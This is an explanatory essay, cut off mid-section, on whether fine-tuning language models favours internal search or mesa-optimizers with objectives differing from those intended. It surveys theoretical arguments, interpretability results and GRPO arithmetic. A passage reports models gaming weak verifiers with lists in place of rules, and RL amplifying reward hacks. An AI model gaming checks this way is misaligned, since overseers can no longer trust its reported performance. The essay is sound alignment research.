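# Whether fine-tuning a pretrained model selects for internal search

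## The claim that fine-tuning selects for internal search

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network processes a very large body of text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model. Fine-tuning then trains the base model on a narrower signal to turn it into a chat assistant, a coding agent or a solver of mathematics problems.

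A base model plausibly works mostly as a large collection of rules of thumb learned from prediction. Fine-tuning might only sharpen those rules and change when each applies. It might instead favour a network that generates several options internally, evaluates them and acts on the best. Some writers on AI safety expect fine-tuning to push models towards this kind of search. They worry that a network that searches for whatever scores well by some internal standard could keep doing so competently in situations where that standard differs from what the developers intended.

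### What the two kinds of fine-tuning do

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, the text so far passes through a fixed stack of layers, each of which computes intermediate numbers called activations, and the last layer's activations are used to produce one token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand forward passes.

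In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given target outputs, such as answers written by people. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, and the examples are usually fixed before training begins. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model produces its own outputs, and the training algorithm updates it according to the reward they receive. The reward may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) similarly describes ordinary fine-tuning as showing the model examples of good answers, and RL as giving it feedback on how useful or correct its own answer was.

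Both signals depend only on outputs, so a correct answer is rewarded whatever computation produced it. Any selection pressure towards search is therefore indirect. Training favours search over other kinds of internal computation only if search earns lower loss (a smaller prediction error) or higher reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that models trained with RL objectives that reward accurate multi-step reasoning have clearly outperformed their supervised counterparts. Such results cannot settle whether training selects for search, because a model could have improved either by learning to search or by learning more and better rules.

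### Rules and look-ahead in tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show the difference. You can play it perfectly by checking a table of rules in order. The first rule is to complete a line if you have two marks in it and the third square is empty. The second is to block the opponent from doing the same. Later rules cover making or preventing a fork (a move that opens two threats at once), and then taking the centre and the corners. One rule avoids a well-known trap by playing an edge when the opponent holds two opposite corners and you hold the centre.

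A look-ahead player has no such entries, only the rules of the game and a way to score finished games, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Suppose it is playing O in the trap, with its O in the centre and X in the top left and bottom right corners. The player tries each of the six empty squares on an internal copy of the board, then every reply, and so on to the end of the game, assuming that each side always picks its best move. The two free corners lose. If O takes the top right, X has to block at the bottom left, which gives X three corners and two open lines. The four edges lead to draws, so the player picks an edge.

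Both players have made the same kind of move, so an observer who saw only their moves could not tell them apart. The difference shows as soon as the rules change so that three in a row loses. The look-ahead player needs only a change of sign in its scoring, while most of the table now leads to bad moves. But look-ahead takes much more computation. From an empty board, without shortcuts, it runs through more than half a million positions to find a move that the table gives in a few checks.

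The rules in the table are heuristics. In a neural network, a heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of a situation to an output without comparing alternatives. Internal search is computation inside the model that generates or extends candidate plans, evaluates them, and uses the result to choose the output. All three steps are required, so a network is not searching if it represents several possible moves but picks one in some other way, or if it computes an evaluation that doesn't affect its choice.

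The strongest programs for chess and Go have long combined tree search with learned heuristics for choosing which branches to explore, but engineers wrote the search by hand, as code outside the network. The claim about fine-tuning is that training can produce a search in the weights without anyone writing one.

### Mesa-optimizers and latent planning

A network that runs such a search is usually called a mesa-optimizer, a term from the AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A training algorithm fits this definition because it searches through possible weights, and the paper calls it the base optimizer (the term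 is unrelated to base models). Sometimes the network it finds is also an optimizer, which makes that network a mesa-optimizer. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below" and was chosen as the opposite of "meta". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger described an optimizer more briefly as a system "internally doing some sort of search according to some objective".

There are then two objectives: the base objective, which training uses to score the network (in RL, generally the expected reward), and the mesa-objective, which the network's own search uses. Programmers don't specify the mesa-objective. It is whatever objective the training algorithm found that performed well during training, and it may differ from the base objective in ways that training never exposed.

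The definition concerns internal structure, not behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap. Similarly, training has optimized an image classifier for accuracy, but the classifier does not generally optimize anything itself. They use tic-tac-toe as an example of a task on which training would not select for a mesa-optimizer, because following simple rules is enough to play perfectly.

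They also acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. Researchers in 2019 could see little of what happens inside a network either, so they expected it to be hard to tell whether a given model qualifies. One practical response is to look for internal search first and treat the represented objective as a further question. For example, a network might search through moves in one board game using an evaluation that means nothing outside that game, and it is debatable whether that amounts to an objective in any worrying sense.

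Much of what researchers report finding inside language models is weaker than search. One example is latent planning, which Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. It requires the model's activations to represent a future token or concept in a way that both causes the model to produce it and shapes the preceding text to fit it. In their example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "a" or "an". In models that plan, features representing "accountant" are already active at that point and make "an" more likely. This doesn't require the model to have weighed "accountant" against "lawyer". A chain of heuristics would be enough, in which the context activates the features for the profession and those features determine the article.

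A probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a model's activations, can detect a plan but cannot show that the model uses it. Showing that takes a causal intervention, which means deliberately changing activations or weights to see whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes "planning-compatible representations", which a probe can detect, from planning sites that are causally active, and finds the first without the second in most of the models it covers. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) includes the causal requirement in its formal definition, under which a model plans for a future token only if some internal feature encodes that token and intervening on the feature also changes the text the model writes leading up to it.

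### Udell's claim in four parts

The claim that fine-tuning favours mesa-optimizers has a compact statement by Udell, in *David Udell's Shortform*, a running collection of brief comments on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. It runs together four assertions that could be true or false separately:

- (a) Supervised training on data without agent-modelling problems presses only weakly towards mesa-optimizers. (An agent-modelling problem is one where the right answer depends on predicting what some goal-directed agent will do.)
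- (b) Training in which the model's actions affect what it is trained on next presses strongly towards them.
- (c) RL fine-tuning of a pretrained bundle of heuristics adds significant pressure.
- (d) Supervised tuning of the same bundle on an explicit agent-modelling task does the same.

The comment gives brief reasons and no experiment. For the weak pressure in (a), Udell suggests that mesa-optimizers are generally capable algorithms, which might beat "brittle bundles of rote heuristics" on many simple tasks. On some simple tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, they would not. Udell's reason for (b) is that a model with influence over its own training can steer away from tasks it would fail. The comment gives no separate argument for (c) and (d), the claims about fine-tuning, though they are the ones that bear on how developers now train models.

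An older argument for (d) comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who suggested that a system able to reason about optimizers, such as people, could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own optimization. If that is right, the argument already applies during pretraining, because people wrote most of the text in a pretraining corpus, and predicting an argument, a negotiation or the next move in a recorded chess game means predicting agents. So (a) does not describe the pretraining of a language model, which involves many agent-modelling problems. The base model might already do some internal search, in which case finding it after fine-tuning would not be evidence about what fine-tuning selects for. Any test of (c) or (d) therefore needs the same measurement on the base model.

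It also matters whether RL builds a new procedure or learns to use an existing one. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) reports a small experiment in which the two are easy to confuse. Agents moved around a gridworld, a simple map of squares, where rewards were rare. Some also had "thinking" actions, which did nothing to the map but changed the agent's internal state by adding to its record of its own past. Agents that started from scratch learned nothing, with or without thinking actions. An agent with multi-task pretraining but no thinking actions slowly began to learn, and one with both learned much faster. The result fits (c) in one respect, since RL worked only when the network was pretrained. The proposed explanation, however, is that thinking actions activate abilities from pretraining, and using a stored ability need not involve comparing options.

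How search could develop from heuristics is mostly conjecture. The forum post *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* sketches one way training might incrementally build a full planner from a set of heuristics, but its author warns that the details are probably very wrong.

### Three places where a search could run

The word "internal" is ambiguous for a language model because the model's computation spans many forward passes and goes partly through readable text.

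A search could run within one forward pass. The network would have to represent candidates, evaluate them and choose one before producing the next token. The number of layers limits the number of sequential steps, so the search would have to be shallow or handle many candidates in parallel.

The search could also run across steps in a recurrent network, which passes activations from each step to the next and can keep working on a plan while it acts. Hubinger and colleagues thought that such memory favours mesa-optimization, since the network can store intermediate results and compute for longer. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have a more limited version. Each layer can read what the layer below computed for earlier tokens, so a plan can stay available, but the number of layers limits how many sequential steps a computation can take through activations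 alone.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, removes that limit because each token the model writes before its answer goes back into the network as input. A model can write down an approach, find the flaw, drop it and try another for thousands of tokens. Much of the talk of models "learning to search" refers to this. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the phrase for RL on reasoning generally. One of its examples is a model with 7 billion parameters that learns "internal autoregressive search" through training on a format and then RL, in repeated rounds of reflecting, acting and exploring. "Internal" there means that the search takes place in the model's own text, with no outside program directing it.

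Whether that makes the model a mesa-optimizer depends on what counts as the system. If the system includes the model's written reasoning, then RL fine-tuning has produced many searchers and (c) looks close to obvious. If the search has to run in the activations, a transcript full of backtracking doesn't settle (c), because a network could produce each line by heuristic. The stricter reading is the one people dispute and the one that matters for oversight, because nobody can detect a search in the activations by reading the transcript.

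Someone who has to judge a particular training run can take the checks in this order:

1. Decide whether the task rewards search, or whether a manageable set of rules would earn as much.
2. Work out what the training signal selects for, including how far the model's own outputs shape its training data.
3. Set the standard of proof by looking at networks in which researchers have confirmed an internal search.
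4. Measure latent planning before and after instruction tuning, the supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests.
5. Test whether RL fine-tuning added procedures that the base model lacks.
6. Find what reasoning training changed inside the model.
7. Tell search in the written reasoning from search in the activations.
8. Where the tuning was supervised, ask whether its tasks required predicting agents.
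9. If the model does search, judge whether it has an objective of its own.

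## Deciding whether the task rewards search

Fine-tuning can favour search only on tasks where search performs better than rules. In tic-tac-toe it doesn't, because a short table of rules already plays perfectly. The tasks developers use for fine-tuning are far bigger, but a large network has room for an enormous number of rules, so size alone is weak evidence that search would do better. Hubinger and colleagues gave two main reasons why it still might, one based on the diversity of the task and the other on compression. They also listed features of the training process that make search more or less likely. Their arguments were theoretical, with no experiments, and they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

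### Diverse tasks

A rule learned in training has to work in every situation where it applies, whereas a search only has to find a good action for the current situation, even if nothing like it came up in training. Search should therefore do better relative to learned rules as situations become more varied. Hubinger and colleagues formalize this argument in a simple model.

The model measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities, so picking one plan out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Suppose a task has N situations and each needs a completely different policy (a policy is a mapping from what the model observes to what it does). Training has P bits to spend. Building a network that can do x bits of optimization for itself, each time it runs, uses up f(x) of them. The rest goes into tuning rules and has to stretch over all N situations. Each situation then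 receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the assumption is that training settles on the x that makes this total largest.

Suppose each bit of search takes 1,000 bits of training. If those 1,000 bits went to rules instead, they would give ten bits to each of 100 situations, which is more than the one bit search would add. Across a million situations, they would give each only a thousandth of a bit, far less than search would. The two are equal when the number of situations, N, is 1,000.

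Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most damaging one here is that no rule helps in more than one situation. Rules for writing code or doing algebra apply to thousands of problems, so the number of different prompts in a fine-tuning set greatly overstates N. Pretraining also gives the base model many rules, which leaves less for search to add, but it may provide parts of a search procedure too, which would make f(x) smaller. It's unclear which effect is larger.

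### The compression argument

The other reason doesn't need a diverse task. It runs as follows:

1. Some tasks need a complex policy, one that would fill a very long list of rules.
2. Training methods tend to find simple solutions in preference to complicated ones that score equally well.
3. Training therefore favours a compressed form of the policy, if there is one.
4. A search procedure is a compressed form, because the weights only need to encode how to find good outputs and not the outputs themselves.
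5. Training therefore favours a network that searches.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a single long maze. A list of every turn gets longer as the maze grows, while a general path-finding program stays the same length. If training strongly favors short descriptions, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one. The argument doesn't apply when the data can't be compressed, as with a classifier trained on random noise, which can only memorize.

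The preference for simplicity in step 2 could have several sources. A small network has few weights, so its solution has to be compact. Developers sometimes add a penalty on large weights or make parts of the network share weights. Neural networks also tend to fit simple functions without any penalty. But training could also favor fast computation, which would work against search, because applying rules worked out once during training is faster than searching on every run.

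### A fixed budget of compute

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, objected that the argument relies on the wrong kind of simplicity. Step 4 uses description length, by which a search is simple because a short program can express it, however long that program takes to run. Vendrov's extreme case is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow for all but very short lists. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's.

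Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, works under different constraints. The architecture fixes the number of layers, the arithmetic in each layer and the memory for intermediate results before training begins. Vendrov gives the example of a budget of at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory. Training then adjusts the weights to produce the best approximate answers within that budget. There is no reward for leaving half of the budget unused, and a search uses compute that a better set of rules could have used, so a short program that searches has no automatic advantage over a long list of heuristics.

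Vendrov allowed an exception for domains with few exploitable regularities, such as RL agents in randomized mazes. If there are no shortcuts to learn, heuristics help little, and search is at little or no disadvantage. A mild preference for simplicity could then be enough to favour search.

He also responded to the most popular example of mesa-optimization, human evolution. Evolution selects DNA, which is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so it has to favour compact designs. Gradient descent instead sets every weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues had pointed out the same difference.

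The objection is strong against step 4, but it leaves open what kind of simplicity training prefers. Vendrov's answer was a low L2 norm, meaning a small sum of squared weights, which needn't go with a short description. Lucius Bushnaq, another forum member, said in the discussion that he had some mathematical hints that the two might be roughly equivalent, and Vendrov agreed that this would matter a great deal to his case. So the compression argument can't by itself settle whether a training run selects for search. It might decide between search and rules where they would otherwise score about the same.

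A strategic task doesn't necessarily reward search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Vendrov offered AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, as a counterexample. StarCraft II is very complex, but Vendrov thought AlphaStar almost certainly doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. Neither judgement was based on inspecting a network's internals.

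### Two meanings of "search"

Two days later, John Wentworth (2022) replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that the sceptics were wrong to picture search as generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Wentworth agreed that this is hopelessly inefficient, but argued that people use constraints to rule out large classes of plans before they have a complete one. Someone planning a grocery trip might start with the calendar, because free time is scarcer than shops. Frozen food has to go straight home, so the trip should come at the end of the day, and then any shop on the way will do.

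Wentworth defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Such a process is retargetable, meaning that the same machinery produces a different plan when given a different goal. He gives two reasons why training might favour it.

There are general ways to produce heuristics. The best understood is to drop some of a problem's constraints and solve the simpler problem that remains. Without its walls, a maze can be solved by walking straight to the exit. The length of that straight line is a rough estimate of the distance left in the real maze, and A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, uses estimates of this kind to decide where to explore next. The same method works for planning shopping trips and for many other problems. A network that had learned it could be general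 without needing as much computation as brute force.

The other reason is that search is recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might go through Sacramento, and finding the way to Sacramento is itself a route-finding problem. A procedure that accepts any start and end point can solve both parts, and it takes less room than a separate procedure for each.

In a comment, Vendrov said the post had changed his mind substantially. He called the existence of general heuristic-generators a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks. He still rejected the compression argument, and he accepted the recursive argument only for recurrent networks. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, so a procedure learned in layer 10 is not available in layer 30 unless training builds it again there. Written reasoning loosens this restriction.

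The remaining dispute is partly about what "search" means. Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best. By that definition, a person who solves a hard problem by analogy and abstraction, looking at a few dozen possibilities, is "not very search-like". Wentworth considers the same person a prime example of search. The two could agree on everything a network computes and still disagree about whether it searches. *Searching for Search* (2022), a later forum post, says it isn't clear what "search" means at all.

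Internal search falls between the two. Here it means generating or extending candidate plans, evaluating them and choosing based on the results. It includes A* and the shopper's method, which both discard partial plans. It requires no minimum number of candidates, but it excludes methods that compute an answer directly, such as Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves a set of linear equations by a fixed series of steps without trying any wrong solutions.

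A network can also pursue a goal effectively without internal search. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) distinguishes two kinds of process that people call optimization. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each, and only its final choice has consequences. A control process acts in the world once and has to adjust as it goes. A thermostat is a simple controller. A heat-seeking missile is a more capable one, which may track its target with a model of the world but still steer by formula. A chess program does both, because it controls a single game by selecting among simulated ones.

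The definition of a mesa-optimizer covers only selection, and Vendrov said explicitly that his objection does too. Training might still favour a sophisticated controller. If a task gives no advantage to search, there is reason to expect no search inside the model, but the model could still have something like a goal.

### Learning within an episode

Some researchers think the question about tasks is almost beside the point, because nearly all RL produces learned optimization of one kind. Lee Sharkey's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), published by the AI safety company Conjecture, concerns agents that learn to learn. Their weights stay fixed during an episode (one attempt at a task), but their activations change in response to what happens, and their performance improves as it would under an RL algorithm. Researchers call this meta-RL or RL². Sharkey lists four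 conditions for it:

- The agent's observations carry information about reward.
- They also carry information about the agent's own past actions.
- The agent has a memory that lasts through the episode.
- Training covers a range of tasks and not just one.

Sharkey argues that these conditions are normal. Most agents can see the effects of what they do, and most useful ones have some memory. Even a single maze becomes a range of tasks if the agent starts from a random position.

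An agent with frozen weights can improve during an episode by following a simple heuristic, without planning. For example, given a row of slot machines with unknown odds, an agent could usually play whichever machine has paid best over its last ten tries and occasionally pick one at random. Its results would improve over the episode, but it would never predict the outcome of a plan or compare one plan with another.

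Sharkey says as much, and adds that search and planning are the real worry. His main reason for expecting them to follow is mathematical. An agent of this kind doesn't know exactly which task it faces. Training pushes it towards choosing each action with the probability

P(action | history) = ∫ P(action | task, history) · P(task | history) d(task)

In words, the agent should consider every task it might face, work out the best action for each, and weight the answers by how likely each task is. An agent could approximate this by imagining a few likely tasks and working through the consequences of its actions in each, which would be planning. It could also learn heuristics that approximate the formula directly, and Sharkey leaves open which of these training would produce.

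How well language models meet the conditions depends on the task. A coding agent that runs tests, reads the errors and tries again meets all four. A model that answers a mathematics question in one attempt gets no outside feedback on whether it succeeded until the episode ends, so it has much less to adapt to.

### A plan of ten moves

The amount of work a search takes can depend heavily on its method. Suppose a puzzle takes ten moves, with four options at each, and only one sequence reaches the goal. A full tree of possibilities has 4^10 = 1,048,576 end points. A search from both ends would instead go five moves forward from the start, reaching 4^5 = 1,024 positions, and five moves back from the goal, reaching about as many. The solution passes through the position that appears in both sets. This search compares about 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 positions, roughly 500 times fewer than the end points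 of the full tree.

Searching from both the start and the goal only works if the goal is a known position and moves can be traced backwards. It suits a maze but not chess, where checkmate can occur in a huge number of final positions. Networks can apparently learn this kind of search, since *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* describes an agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban whose internal procedure closely resembles a parallel search from both ends.

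With 50 serial steps, a network of fixed depth can't check 2,048 positions one after another in a single forward pass, but it could expand them all in parallel, in five rounds from each end, and then look for a match. Memory then becomes the limit. Vendrov's 100 kilobytes would allow about 50 bytes for each of the 2,048 positions, which may be enough to describe a simple puzzle, but less than one bit for each end point of the full tree. Real language models have more memory than this, but every extra move multiplies the full tree by four, so a thousandfold increase in memory allows only about five more moves.

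If the puzzle has few distinct positions, there is a more efficient method. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with k layers (for k of at least 3) can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead on a map given in its prompt. The internal representation of each position holds the set of positions reachable from it, and each further layer roughly doubles the reach by merging these sets. Six layers can look nine steps ahead and seven layers can look 17, so a ten-move plan needs seven. The construction requires the whole map in the prompt and representations that widen with the number of positions, so it suits a maze with a few hundred squares but not a game with a million branches.

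The alternative to search is a table of rules. For one puzzle with one starting point, the table needs ten entries. For a fixed maze of 1,000 squares with any start and any goal, it needs a million entries, each storing one of four moves. That comes to 250 kilobytes, which is tiny next to the weights of a language model, so memorizing a fixed maze is easy.

If every episode brings a new maze, the table is useless and the model has to rely on general rules, such as heading towards the goal. How much search could add then depends on how good those rules are. A rule that picks the right move 90% of the time makes ten moves without a mistake in about 35% of attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time does so in about 90%. If mistakes are fatal, perfect search would gain about 65 percentage points over the weaker rule but only about ten over the better one. The gain is smaller still if the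 model can notice a wrong turn and go back.

### Whether training can find the search

Even where search would perform better, training may not produce it. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a partial search procedure may not improve performance at all. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability, meaning that there has to be a path of more or less steady improvement from the starting network to one that searches.

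*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) shows how serious the problem can be. The task uses a star-shaped map with several branches of equal length extending from a centre. The prompt lists the connections and names the end of one branch, and the model has to give the first node on that branch in a single forward pass. The branches look alike near the centre, so local features can't identify the right one. Each training run used branches of only one length, and the model was trained only on the final answer.

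A small transformer trained from scratch learned to solve puzzles that need three steps of look-ahead. Fine-tuned versions of the vastly larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven with a few examples in its prompt. Language models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps did no better than guessing, yet models trained on five steps could then solve puzzles of up to eight. So these networks were capable of the longer computation but did not learn it from training directly on the longer puzzles.

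Including easier cases in training makes a large difference. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems reached at least 15 steps with almost perfect accuracy. Models that could write out the steps did even better, learning 20-step puzzles in 20 training updates. Using a larger network helps less reliably. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that transformers given the right training data learned to merge paths, much as in Ma and Sojoudi's proof. But training became harder as the maps grew, and bigger models did no better.

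The star puzzle also shows that a task can seem to require comparing branches when it doesn't. Each node on a branch has only one predecessor, so a model can start from the target and trace the connections back to the centre without considering any other branch. Attention patterns in the small transformer suggest that it did this, which requires looking several steps ahead but not necessarily searching.

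### Task features for and against search

The most direct check is to write a simple search for the task, write or train a simple set of rules, and compare their rewards. If the search gets hardly more reward, the task puts little pressure on a model to learn one. Where that isn't practical, the features below give a rough indication, though no single row is decisive. Search has an advantage when instances are novel and simple rules do poorly. The range of difficulty and the room for intermediate steps affect whether a model can learn to search during training.

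| Feature | Speaks for search | Speaks for heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Almost every instance is new in ways that change the right answer | The same instances, or close variants, recur |
| Regularities | Few shortcuts, as in randomized mazes | Visible features usually indicate the right move |
| Goals | The goal changes from one instance to the next | One fixed goal throughout |
| Mistakes | An early error ruins the result and shows only at the end | Errors show quickly and the model can correct them |
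| Consequences | The model can predict what each option leads to | Outcomes are unknown or too noisy to predict |
| Size of the problem | Few distinct positions, or a known goal to work back from | Too many possibilities for the available compute |
| Range of difficulty | Easy and hard cases together, so that a partial search already earns reward | Only hard cases, with no credit for partial success |
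| Room for intermediate steps | Recurrent memory or written reasoning | The answer has to come from one forward pass |
| Outside help | None | Hand-written code already does the searching |

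## What each training signal selects for

Even on a task where search would get more reward, what a model learns depends on the training signal. Every training step makes some pieces of text more likely and others less likely. Training methods differ in where that text comes from and how much weight they give each piece.

### How the methods weight their examples

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the widely used RL algorithm GRPO, puts the main fine-tuning methods into one formula:

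update = average over outputs of (coefficient × the change in weights that makes the output more likely)

In supervised fine-tuning, the outputs are answers that people selected, and the coefficient is always 1. Next-token prediction fits the formula too, with ordinary text in place of selected answers. In rejection fine-tuning, the model answers each question several times, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. The coefficient is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Policy-gradient RL, which includes GRPO and the older PPO, also trains on the model's own answers, but its coefficient, called the advantage, is negative for an answer that did worse than expected.

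| Method | Text the model trains on | Coefficient | What becomes stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | A large corpus, mostly by people | 1 | Whatever helps predict the text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Selected answers | 1 | Whatever helps reproduce those answers, mistakes included |
| Rejection fine-tuning | The model's own correct answers | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | Whatever is common in correct answers |
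| Policy-gradient RL | The model's own answers, sampled afresh as it changes | Positive if better than expected, negative if worse | Whatever is more common in good answers than in bad ones |

*DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of rejection fine-tuning to test whether fresh samples help. One samples all its answers before training starts, and the other, the online version, keeps sampling from the current model. They performed about equally early in training, but the online version was well ahead later, when the model had moved further from its starting point. GRPO outperformed both versions.

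### A worked example of GRPO

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model answers the same question G times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the basic version, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. The algorithm also limits how much one update can change the model. It usually adds a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, such as the model before RL.

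Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

Suppose the model checks its work in both successes and two of the failures. The unrounded advantages of those four attempts sum to +2.31, so the update makes checking more likely. A shortcut that appears in one success and five failures has a total advantage of −1.15, so the update makes it less likely.

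Rejection fine-tuning uses only the successes, so the checking step gets +2 and the shortcut +1. These totals exaggerate the difference between the methods, because they count the shortcut as strengthened even though training on a success that avoids it makes it less likely. The shortcut appears in six of the eight attempts but only one of the two successes. If using it is a simple yes-or-no choice, a model that imitated its successes would go from using it 75% of the time to about 50%. GRPO's totals don't need this correction because the advantages in a group add up to zero.

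Either way, the update reinforces whatever goes with success, whether search or a heuristic. The checking step would get +2.31 whether it was part of a real comparison of options or a phrase that the model writes out of habit. It would get the same total if it had contributed nothing and only happened to appear in the correct attempts, although such coincidences should tend to cancel out over many problems. Similarly, if a search and a heuristic inside the network both make a successful token more likely, the update can strengthen both.

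### Which problems teach anything

A group teaches nothing if its attempts all succeed or all fail, because every advantage is then zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact version of this for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of G attempts succeed, the GRPO update for that problem is

√(k(G − k)) / G × (average direction of the successes − average direction of the failures)

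where an attempt's direction is the change in weights that would make it more likely. The multiplier is the group's standard deviation. It is 0.433 in the example above, 0.5 for an even split, and zero if all eight attempts agree.

If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about 66% of its groups of eight attempts contain no success. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would provide no training signal on Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. At a 5% success rate, it takes 69 attempts to get 95% of the update that a very large group would give.

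The pressure towards search is weak on the problems where search would help most. If heuristics almost always fail on a problem and the model rarely searches successfully, most groups of attempts contain no success to learn from. If heuristics almost always work, search can add little. Most of the learning comes from problems in between, so those are the ones to examine in a given run. If simple heuristics explain which attempts succeed on those problems, the run is mostly training heuristics.

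### Shortcuts that pass the checker

The reward also depends on what the checker accepts. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in which some trains go east and others west, and the model has to find the rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car." One natural way to find such a rule is to propose candidates and test them against the examples, which is a kind of search.

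Some models listed the trains that go east instead of giving a rule. A checker that only tests whether an answer labels each train correctly accepts such a list. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, because a real rule still works after renaming but a list of names doesn't.

They then trained two copies of one base model with the same RL method but different checkers. With the weak checker, scores on the original puzzles and scores after renaming began to diverge midway through training, and the gap kept growing. With the checker that renamed the trains, the gap stayed near zero. So training on a task that seems to require search can reward a model for producing a list instead.

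GPT-5-mini produced more shortcuts as reasoning effort increased, with none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. All of these results come from one family of puzzles. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites evidence that RL also amplifies reward hacks a model picked up in earlier fine-tuning.

### When search and heuristics both succeed

If two strategies both reach the right answer, the reward doesn't distinguish them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what happens then with an equation from evolutionary biology. They group a model's possible answers to a prompt into strategies. In its basic form, the equation says that

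change in p = p × (f − average f)

where p is the probability of a strategy and f is its fitness, here the average advantage it earns. Strategies that do better than average become more common.

In one analysis of GRPO, the correct strategy with the highest starting probability eventually replaces the others, because the model samples it more often and training therefore reinforces it more. A strategy that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Suppose a base model solves a problem by heuristic in 30% of attempts, solves it by written search in 10%, and fails in the rest. After training, it would use the heuristic in nearly every attempt.

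Random errors by the checker mostly don't change this outcome. In the model, training reaches the same final accuracy whenever the checker accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, and a smaller difference only makes training slower. For example, a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a difference of 0.6. But a shortcut that passes every time, like the list of trains, is a consistent error, so training rewards it as if it were a correct strategy.

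Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove something similar for reasoning with several steps in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*. To decide whether 3.9 is larger than 3.11, a model can compare the digits from left to right or do the arithmetic, but to compare 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0, it has to do the arithmetic. In their mathematical model, the base model takes the easy route often and the harder route rarely. Given enough training, rejection fine-tuning, PPO and GRPO without a KL penalty all drive the harder route's probability towards zero, and the model then fails on problems that only that route can solve. Leaving easy problems out of training or adding a KL penalty helps preserve the harder route.

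Written search will often be the rarer route in a base model because it takes more steps, so these analyses suggest that RL could reduce search on problems where a common heuristic works. Both analyses study setups far simpler than a real language model, as Bu and colleagues stress about their own. Rad and colleagues also treat each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all prompts. In a real network, a search procedure that works across many prompts could therefore be reinforced more than a heuristic that works on only a few.

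### Better planning without search

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* compares supervised fine-tuning, policy gradient and Q-learning (an RL method that learns to predict how much reward each action will bring) on the task of writing a route between two points on a map of one-way links. The model is given example routes but not the map, and it is tested on pairs of points that were absent from training. The experiments used a single-layer transformer on a random map of 100 points and on a map for Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, in which each point is an arrangement of the blocks.

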